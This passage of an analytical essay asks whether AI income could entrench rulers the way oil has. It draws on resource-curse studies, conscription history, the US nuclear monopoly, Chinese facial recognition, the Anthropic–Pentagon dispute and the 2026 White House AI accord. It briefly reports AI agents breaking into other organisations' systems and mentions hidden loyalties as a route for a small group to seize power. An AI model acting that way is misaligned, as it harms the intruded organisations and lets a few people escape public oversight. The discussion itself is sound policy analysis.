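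Ross also tested several reasons why oil might have this effect. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but didn't have significantly larger ones. The tests, which Ross calls suggestive, support the idea that rulers use oil money to avoid taxing people and to pay for repression, but each leaves most of the effect unexplained.

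A more serious problem is that Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Researchers often deal with this with a fixed-effects model, which compares each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that when he used one, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using data that began in 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, democracy seemed to decline as resource income grew in eight and to improve in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a statistical model covering 163 countries up to 2006, higher oil income also went with slightly more democracy, and they concluded that there was no resource curse.

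Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that most of those two centuries contain little information about oil. Nobody produced a barrel before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four countries produced more than $100 worth per person a year in today's money, compared with 49 by 2006.

They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had mostly compared oil states with their own past. Oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries did so much faster, so this comparison could hide oil's effect. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies with less than $100 of oil per person became democracies more than twice as often as those with more. With the cutoff at $500, they did so five times as often.

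The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate depends heavily on the year chosen for the start of the change. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an additional $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They also calculate that oil explains only about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984.

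Other studies haven't settled whether oil hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, used several statistical methods and three measures of democracy, and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person. Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that oil was associated with less democracy overall, though the relationship varied with a country's region and institutions.

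Together, these studies make it fairly likely that oil has helped autocratic governments survive since about 1980. They contain much less evidence that it has destroyed established democracies. Andersen and Ross cite several studies which find that oil stops autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. If AI income works the same way, the clearest danger is that dictatorships will last longer.

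Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to protect dictators around 1980 because governments had taken control of the income from it. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. If they are right, this counts against state ownership of AI companies as a way to benefit citizens. But the earlier arrangement hadn't done much for citizens either, since foreign shareholders received much of the profit. Andersen and Ross also admit that they can't prove their explanation without better data on nationalisation. Oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, which would have strengthened oil-rich governments even under the old contracts.

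### Institutions before the money

Some countries have become rich from natural resources and shared the benefits widely. Frederick van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural resources curse or blessing*, asks why Norway and Botswana did so much better than other resource-rich countries. One possible answer is the exchange rate, because exporting a lot of oil makes a country's currency more expensive, which can put its factories out of business. Another is the quality of the country's institutions.

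*Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) tested the second answer with data on economic growth from 1965 to 1990. The study split 42 countries where resource exports made up more than a tenth of GDP into two equal groups by the quality of their institutions. In the group with worse institutions, annual growth was about 0.85 percentage points lower when resource exports were 20% of GDP rather than 10%. That difference would leave the economy roughly a fifth smaller after 25 years. In the other group, the difference was 0.09 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

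The better group included Venezuela, Cameroon and Gabon as well as Norway, so its members weren't all well governed. This suggests that a country can avoid slower growth without being governed as well as Norway. But growth doesn't measure who receives the income, and Gabon's economy could grow while the president's family took most of the gains.

Mehlum and colleagues explain their result with a model in which business people either produce goods or grab a share of the resource income, for example through corruption. Let *λ* be what a producer receives from the resource for each unit that a grabber receives. If *λ* is 0, grabbers take everything. If it is 1, grabbing brings no advantage. Everybody chooses production as long as *λ* is at least

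*λ** = *R* / (*R* + *P*)

where *R* is the income from the resource and *P* is the total profit from production when everyone produces. Suppose *P* is 300. With a resource income of 100, the threshold is 0.25, so a country can tolerate quite a lot of corruption before people abandon production for grabbing. With a resource income of 2,700, the threshold is 0.9. If AI brought the government 30,000, it would be 0.99, and almost any advantage for insiders would draw people away from useful work.

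In this model, a country whose institutions coped well with an oil boom might therefore fail to cope with a much larger income from AI. But AI would probably also raise the profits from production, which would lower the threshold. The model's country also suffers when talented people stop producing, whereas this might barely affect an automated economy.

The test also takes each country's institutions as given. In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), Mehlum and colleagues consider the possibility that resource income also makes institutions worse. The money would then harm a country that started with bad institutions, and harm it more as its courts and civil service decayed. Tomas Havranek, Roman Horvath and Ayaz Zeynalov (2016) collected 605 estimates of how natural resources affect growth. About 40% were negative, 40% showed no effect and 20% were positive. Whether a study allowed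 for institutions was among the main reasons for the differences, which gives some support to Mehlum and colleagues' emphasis on institutions.

Norway and Equatorial Guinea are the usual examples of the two extremes. Oman should be compared with them because it was an autocracy like Equatorial Guinea and had about the same resource income per person.

| | Norway | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
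| Before large oil income | Stable democracy, little corruption, independent press | Absolute monarchy with hardly any schools | Dictatorship that had killed or driven out much of the population |
| Rulers since then | Elected governments | One sultan from 1970 to 2020 | One president since 1979 |
| Resource income | About 30% of state revenue | Slightly over $8,000 per person a year, 1995–2014 | Slightly over $8,000 per person a year, 1995–2014 |
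| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 1971 | About 15 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 2010 | About 3 | 9 | 109 |

Norway was one of Europe's poorest countries in 1900, but it had been an independent democracy for more than 60 years when companies found oil there in 1969. Its public wealth fund, which invests the oil money for the whole country, holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. The government aims to spend only about 3% of the fund each year, or about $9,000 per person. Equatorial Guinea earned a similar amount per person from its resources each year, but the money went mainly to the president's small circle.

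The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats with oil money build hospitals and schools when they fear a revolt. This may explain the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, neither of which is a democracy. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, rebels controlled much of the south of the country, and his government fought them while building clinics and roads. President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea faced no comparable movement. For years he also relied on a guard of Moroccan soldiers, so his safety depended less on the loyalty of his own people.

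Oman shows that citizens can become healthier and better educated under a ruler who doesn't need their taxes or let them choose the government. But Oman's ruler acted partly because he could have lost a war to some of his citizens. An AI system that detected rebels early and supplied its own guards would put a ruler in a position closer to Obiang's.

Three countries can't prove a general rule, and Norway differed from the other two in far more than its constitution. But a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti supports part of the contrast. It found that most of the countries it examined became less democratic after discovering oil, though those that were already fairly democratic did not. This makes it important to strengthen courts, the press and the civil service before income from AI arrives.

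### Windfalls in Brazilian towns

Comparing places within one country avoids many of the differences that separate countries such as Norway and Nigeria. Ross's later review, *Politics of the resource curse*, lists data on regions within countries among the needs of research on the subject. Brazil suits such comparisons because oil production varies greatly among municipalities that share the same national laws, courts and currency.

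Caselli and Michaels compared Brazilian municipalities with different amounts of oil in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (2013). Municipalities with more oil received more revenue and reported spending correspondingly more on public services. But surveys and official records showed that infrastructure, public services, payments to households and household incomes improved much less than the reported spending implied, if they improved at all. In the 2009 version of the study, they also used reports from the Brazilian media and federal police to find out where the money might have gone. Municipalities with very large oil output had more alleged illegal activity involving mayors.

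Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini, Roberto Perotti and Guido Tabellini studied a different kind of windfall in *The Political Resource Curse* (2013). Brazil's federal government pays each town a grant that jumps when its population passes certain thresholds, the first at 10,188 people. A town of 10,100 and a town of 10,300 are otherwise much alike, so comparing them is close to an experiment. Federal auditors also inspected towns chosen by lottery, which gave Brollo and her colleagues a measure of corruption that didn't depend on complaints from rivals. The towns with larger grants had more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor, yet their sitting mayors were more likely to win re-election.

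These results suggest that elections may not make a government share its AI income, since all these mayors had to face voters. In the model Brollo and colleagues use, a larger budget lets a mayor steal more and still provide enough to satisfy the public, who can't see how much money arrived. A finance minister whose ministry earned income from secret military AI might have the same advantage.

But Brazilian mayors had less power than a head of state. They couldn't close newspapers, dismiss the federal auditors or stop an unhappy family from moving to the next town. So although the findings are good evidence that money without taxation encourages theft, they are poor evidence about whether it encourages dictatorship.

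### Where AI income differs from oil income

AI income would resemble oil income in three ways that appear in nearly all explanations for the resource curse. A small number of people could produce it, the state could collect it by taxing or owning a few large sites, and citizens might have no reliable idea how much it was worth.

Some differences from oil states would make an AI state more dangerous. Iran earned enormous sums from oil in 1978, but the Shah's government still needed workers to pump it. When they went on strike that autumn, production fell within weeks from nearly six million barrels a day to under two million. The Shah also needed soldiers, and oil money didn't guarantee their obedience. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and his government fell. A state with aligned AI might need far fewer workers to produce its income and far fewer soldiers to defend the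 government.

Oil states have other reasons to care about their people's skills. Oil fields run out, and a sudden fall in prices can force a government to rely on taxes again. Jordan, which depended heavily on foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad, faced stronger demands for representation when both declined in the 1980s. Unlike an oil field, AI doesn't run out. A Kuwaiti engineer can also do valuable work outside the oil industry, but a sufficiently capable AI system could replace her there too.

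Other differences between AI and oil favour citizens. Companies can copy methods for building AI and people can copy published models, whereas nobody can copy an oil field. If many suppliers offered similar systems, competition would drive prices down, so customers would get cheaper goods and the government would have much less excess profit to capture. This protection is weaker if a government controls the chips or keeps the best systems for itself.

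Oil exporters can also sell nearly all their oil abroad, which lets them ignore poverty at home. An AI company that sells legal advice or medical help to households needs customers who can pay, so a state that taxed such companies would lose revenue if its citizens became destitute. A government that earned its AI income from foreigners, or used its systems mainly for the police and army, wouldn't have this reason to protect people's incomes.

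### Mass armies, votes and taxes

Rulers have sometimes needed more from ordinary people, as Britain's did in the First World War, when millions of British men served. The Representation of the People Act 1918 raised the number of voters from under 8 million to over 21 million by giving the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to women over 30 who met a property test. Parliament evidently saw some connection between fighting and voting, since the act also gave the vote to men of 19 who had served in the war and took it away from conscientious objectors for five years.

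In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni explain why an elite that needs conscripts to fight hard might give them the vote. Conscripts can turn up without fighting hard, and officers can't watch everyone. A promise of enough money after the war would persuade soldiers to accept the danger if they believed it, but once the war is won the elite has no reason to pay. Giving soldiers the vote lets them secure the money themselves.

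In the model, the elite gives up power only when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is weak, the elite can win without concessions. If it is very strong, people believe the elite's promise to pay them, because the elite will soon need them again. When the threat is moderate, people doubt that promise, so the elite gives them the vote to get them to fight hard. A ruler with machines that fight as hard as they are told could face any level of threat without offering soldiers payment or the vote.

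In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. They found that countries that mobilised large armies for the world wars raised their top rates much more than countries that didn't. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. They found that the spread of the vote had much less effect on its own. They attribute the tax increases more to ideas about fairness than to bargaining. People argued that if the state forced poor men to risk their lives, it should also take more from those who stayed at home and made money.

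*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), which they wrote with Massimiliano Onorato, examines why mass armies appeared and disappeared among thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways let nineteenth-century governments move and supply millions of soldiers. Later, precise long-range weapons made such large armies less useful. Automated armies would continue this decades-long shift away from mass armies.

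Each of these accounts has weaknesses. Wars are expensive, so governments would have needed more revenue whether or not they conscripted anyone. Scheve and Stasavage can reply that this explains higher taxes but not why they fell so heavily on the rich. But top American rates also rose in peacetime, from 25% to 63% in 1932 and to 79% in 1936, during the Depression. Adam Przeworski's worldwide study *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) concludes that poor men gained the vote mainly because of the threat of unrest, and women mainly because of competition between parties.

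Conscription has often failed to bring political rights. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history while holding elections with one candidate. Hundreds of thousands of Black Americans served in the First World War and came home to Southern states that prevented most of them from voting until the 1960s. Political rights have also expanded without a mass war, as when women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893. Needing soldiers can give a government a reason to make concessions, but it may raise an army through force or nationalism instead.

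Evidence from after conscription ended is more relevant to AI. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011, and citizens of both countries kept the vote. The top US income tax rate did fall from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, though this had many causes. This suggests that citizens can keep political rights for decades after the military reason for them has weakened, though material concessions may be less secure.

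The end of conscription, however, reduced citizens' leverage much less than AI could. Volunteer armies still have to recruit citizens, pay them and keep their loyalty, and both governments continued to depend on taxpayers. No democracy has yet shown whether established rights would survive if every form of citizen leverage disappeared within a few years, as AI could make happen. Scheve and Stasavage's argument about fairness might hold up better than the argument about bargaining, since people who lost their work to the state's machines could also reasonably ask for compensation.

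### The American nuclear monopoly

Between the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 and the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It gained less abroad than many people expected. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, helped Communists take over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin that June. President Truman sent bombers to Britain, but the Western allies withstood the blockade mainly by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

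The American nuclear monopoly had practical limits. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The threat of nuclear attack was also too extreme for most disputes, so Stalin could reasonably doubt that Truman would destroy Moscow over the railway to Berlin.

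When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some prominent people wanted it to use that advantage, but Truman refused to start a preventive war. In 1946 his government proposed at the United Nations that an international agency control nuclear materials, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union objected that it would have to accept inspections while the Americans still had a monopoly. A state with a lead in AI could make a similar offer and meet the same distrust.

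Allies didn't share much of the advantage either. British scientists had helped build the bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the United States from giving most nuclear information to other governments, even friendly ones. Britain had to develop its own weapon, which it tested in 1952.

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. Congress then gave custody of the weapons to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and set up a joint committee to oversee it. Truman refused the armed forces' request for custody in 1948. The president alone could order an attack, but for a time he would have had to get the weapons from one organisation and the aircraft from another. An AI system may have no such division unless its designers build one in.

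Secrecy made this oversight weaker than it looked. Very few members of Congress knew how many bombs existed. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the nuclear programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent, to learn how the body absorbs it. The public heard the full story only in the 1990s. Voters couldn't punish officials for experiments they didn't know about, even though the government was democratic throughout.

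Ordinary Americans seem to have gained little from the nuclear monopoly beyond whatever protection it gave them from attack. From 1946, hospitals received radioactive isotopes for research and treatment, but other countries could have produced those too, and commercial nuclear electricity came years later. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.6 million within two years, partly because the war was over and partly because leaders trusted the bomb to deter another. The draft lapsed in 1947, but the government found it still needed soldiers despite the monopoly, and Congress restored the draft in 1948 as relations with Moscow worsened.

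The most generous social programme of the period, the GI Bill, paid for the education or training of nearly eight million veterans. Congress passed it in 1944, before the first atomic bomb test, to reward military service. Americans benefited more from their government's earlier need for soldiers than from its possession of a decisive weapon.

Truman's restraint is limited evidence about what a democracy with a strategic advantage in AI would do, because he had few bombs, a tired army and a public that wanted its soldiers home, and using a nuclear weapon meant killing a huge number of people. An aligned AI system could give a president many smaller options that would be much easier to approve, from reading a rival's messages to disabling its air defences.

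## How governments already use and direct AI

Governments already use AI for some smaller jobs, such as recognising faces in crowds and helping to plan military operations, though none of their present systems could run a state. Officials and companies already have to decide who may use AI, against whom and on what terms. Their decisions show which incentives they face before the technology becomes much more powerful.

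### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best statistical evidence concerns China's police. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether local governments buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, and matched them by prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with contracts in a Finance Ministry database. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with facial-recognition companies. In one, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

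Police in China bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. A booming city might have both more protests and a larger police budget, so Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using only the unrest that local weather predicted when there was unrest elsewhere in the country. Weather can change how many people protest but is unlikely to change a police budget. This method gave a larger effect, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

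Police buy these systems where they expect trouble, which makes it harder to show that the purchases worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest rose in different prefectures when the weather favoured it. If such weather brought four extra incidents to a prefecture with an average amount of police facial recognition, it would bring about three to a prefecture with one standard deviation more. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by half. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference.

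AI that hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies bought didn't have this effect either, so the explanation probably isn't that modern, well-run local governments have less unrest. But the police systems weren't distributed at random, and in two of the four versions of the main test the result isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

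They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and that more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small, measured case of a government needing fewer people to keep order. It still needed the desk officers, who could in principle ignore a match or warn the person the system had found.

Less unrest can be good or bad for the public. The incidents include demands for material aid, so a prefecture with fewer of them may have happier residents or residents who are afraid to ask. Chinese authorities also use AI to fight crime, manage traffic and monitor pollution, and one product in the data helps parents find lost children. If a city's cameras reduced both robbery and protest, its residents would have more safety but less political voice. Beraja and colleagues didn't measure crime, so their results don't show how much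 safety people gained.

The companies that won police contracts gained from them. Two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, or 49% more. Many were commercial, and these companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts suffered.

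This finding weakens one economic reason for a ruler to limit repression. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory, suppressing people's ability to organise shrinks the economy and so reduces the ruler's tax revenue. In this industry, spending on repression seems to have helped companies grow. But the finding covers only one industry, and frightened citizens may have worked or invested less elsewhere.

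### What Anthropic refused to sell

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. American forces then used its model, Claude, in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that they used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

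Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company drop both limits and accept all lawful uses, but it refused.

The conservative site PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes Anthropic's objections to using AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The company argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets alone, and that AI could threaten Americans' privacy on a large scale. Better alignment would weaken the objection to weapons, because a dependable system would hit fewer wrong targets, but it would strengthen the objection to surveillance, because a government can spy on more people with a reliable, compliant system.

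The department's main argument was about dependability. According to court records, Claude refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Officials feared it might refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, put the complaint more bluntly on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" He said Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management, which is much broader than the two limits in other accounts.

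There is also a democratic argument for the department's position, since Americans elect the president and Congress but did not elect Anthropic to decide how the army may fight. This is a good reason for elected officials to make the rules, but a weaker reason to require a company to sell them a product for every use they consider lawful. The government had other ways to respond to a supplier that refused.

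### How the government responded

In March 2026 the department formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", though it could have ended the contract and bought another model. It normally keeps this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and Thubron reports that no American company is known to have received it before. Defence contractors then had to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's models in military work, but they could still use them for other customers, and civilian agencies could keep using Claude.

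Freedom Bunker, again relaying CNBC, reports that the armed forces still used Anthropic's Claude models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The department was therefore relying in wartime on a system that it had already called a security risk or was about to.

Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul. As one of the world's largest AI companies, it could evidently afford to refuse, but a smaller company that sold mainly to the armed forces might not have survived the same treatment.

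### Two laws and two rulings

The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains how the company won one case and lost the other.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
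| Conduct it covers | Mainly sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Acts by "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 2026 | For the department, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. She saw no basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

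The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that the definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude once it was in service. The judges thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

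Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. The judges disagreed mainly over the word "manipulate". On the majority's reading, a developer can manipulate a system by openly training it to refuse certain tasks. Since every major developer trains its models to refuse something, the department could label almost any major developer a supply chain risk.

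Henderson's reading is more persuasive because the department knew about Anthropic's two limits in advance and could have planned around them. The majority still had a point about how AI differs from other products. If a contract forbids an army to use a truck in a certain country, the army can drive it there anyway and argue in court later, but a model that refuses stops the operation immediately.

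On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign companies to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that other American companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 18 November the government replied that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael said that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities". Both rulings remained in force.

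### Who decides what an aligned system may do

Both courts ruled only on how the government may treat a company that refuses to help, not on whether the army may use AI for mass surveillance or to kill without human approval. The department failed to make Anthropic change its terms, but it made refusing very expensive, which other companies will have noticed.

A supplier's refusal is also a weaker protection than a soldier's. A coup that needs 20 commanders can fail if one of them refuses, whereas a ministry that can choose among five AI companies needs only one to agree. If each company independently has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is only about 3% (0.5⁵). Anthropic's limits kept Claude out of certain uses, but they couldn't stop the army from pursuing those uses with another company's system.

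Congress could write Anthropic's two limits into law. The limits would then bind the department whichever company it bought from, and "all lawful uses" would no longer include the uses they prohibit. Without such a law, the department's lawyers mostly decide which uses are lawful. A citizen under surveillance can challenge their view in court only after finding out about it, which may take years.

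The appeals court's ruling could also make law-following AI harder to sell to the armed forces. O'Keefe and colleagues want government systems to refuse unlawful orders. But Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear losing functions that it "deems contractually authorized and necessary". If a model refused an order as illegal and the department's lawyers disagreed, the department could describe the refusal as the same kind of risk. No court has considered that case, and a court might treat a refusal based on a clear statute differently from one based on a company's policy.

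### The delay of GPT-5.6

Anthropic could at least challenge a formal decision that cited a statute, but the government's influence over OpenAI in June 2026 left a court much less to examine.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for standards for releasing the most capable models. Later that month, a Commerce Department directive banning foreign users made Anthropic suspend its newest models. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy then asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

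OpenAI agreed. It planned to start with 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). Officials tested the model, and OpenAI made what Altman called "many changes" after discussions with them. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited launch.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a limited release wasn't OpenAI's preferred way to launch models. A White House official denied giving the company a "green light", saying it didn't need one. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. The Information calls such limited releases a "new normal" after the administration's confrontation with Anthropic. OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns. Altman told employees that the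 limited release was the best way to make the model widely available as soon as possible.

The public may well have benefited. GPT-5.6 was better than earlier models at cybersecurity tasks, and the two weeks were worthwhile if officials found a weakness that criminals could have used against hospitals or banks. But outsiders have little way to check. In August the administration and several AI companies reviewed a voluntary framework for testing models, which the administration didn't publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026).

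Choosing the first customers also gave officials a favour to hand out. A bank that gets a strong model early can repair its software before its competitors, and a company left off the list has no published criteria to appeal to. There is no evidence that officials used the GPT-5.6 list to reward friends. In selectorate theory, though, early access is a private good, and a ruler who needed only a few supporters would have a strong reason to reward them with it.

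### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

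Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement doesn't set up a common auditor or a single method of testing. The companies will meet to develop standards, and the agreement leaves open whether these should later become law.

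These checks could be useful. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and an outside evaluator might notice problems that a company under pressure to release a product would rather ignore. But Basu (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and no law requires a company to keep its promise.

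The accord deals almost entirely with alignment in the narrow sense. Its stated aim is that a company's technology "behaves as intended", but it doesn't specify whose intentions count. Nothing in its four layers of checks restricts what officials may ask an AI system to do, so it lacks a constitution's limits on government, although Trump called it "almost like a constitution". A company could meet every commitment and still supply a perfectly obedient surveillance system. The accord also doesn't list hidden loyalties among the things to test for, although Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider them one of the main ways a small group could seize power.

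On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. He later said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that such a rule could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A president who could dictate the words companies use about AI would have some influence over public debate about it.

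### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, its chair. The Force is to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. It is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its 120-day deadline would fall on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

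The Force has no statutory authority, so a company could ignore its advice without breaking the law. But Clayton also oversees the country's intelligence agencies, which have obvious uses for AI in surveillance. If his plans recommended more monitoring of AI users to catch criminals, those agencies could benefit. Civil liberties groups may raise this concern when the Force consults them, but they can't require it to act on what they say.

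The Justice Department's own task force has more direct power. It is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, and it recommends which AI cases prosecutors should prioritize. According to the National Law Review, it can also ask parts of the department to notify it before they open AI investigations or bring charges. A few political appointees can therefore learn early about a case against a company the president likes or dislikes. The task force also advises on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", which fits awkwardly with enforcement.

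Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* is openly scornful of the administration's plans. It argues that technology companies go along with Trump because they want government contracts, and it expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to investigate their dealings with him. If it is right, the elections will let voters find out more about arrangements that officials and companies made in private. Mint's columnist is milder and calls the focus on threats a fine starting place for a government that until recently paid AI little attention. Neither the task force's assignment nor the accord deals with how ordinary citizens might share in the income from AI.

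### How far these cases extend to stronger systems

Chinese police now have facial recognition systems that seem to reduce unrest, but it would be a mistake to extend the estimated effect to much stronger systems. If each additional standard deviation of facial recognition always reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by the same amount, about four would eliminate that effect. But this assumes a linear relationship, and few if any prefectures had that much facial recognition. Protesters may also learn to wear masks or organise in small groups. A stronger system might defeat these tactics and replace the desk officers too, but the Chinese data can't confirm this.

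The dispute over Claude took place when the department could replace one supplier with another. A company with a system far better than anyone else's might be in a stronger position, because the army would lose much more by excluding it. There was a hint of this in May 2026. The department had already labelled Anthropic a risk, but Michael described Mythos, the company's model for finding software flaws, as "a separate national security moment" that needed handling across the whole government. But a government that badly needed a system might take it over rather than accept its maker's limits.

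Faster progress would also make control over releases more valuable. If AI sped up research as much as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, the two-week head start that approved partners had with GPT-5.6 would equal nearly five months of progress at today's pace.

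## Proposals to give citizens a share

In 2026 two AI companies, a senator and the president each suggested giving the public a share of the wealth from AI. Most plans would put company shares in a fund, but they differ in how much people would get, who would vote the shares and who could cancel the arrangement. Who could cancel it may matter most in the long run, if AI leaves citizens with little leverage to defend their payments.

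### Who would own the shares

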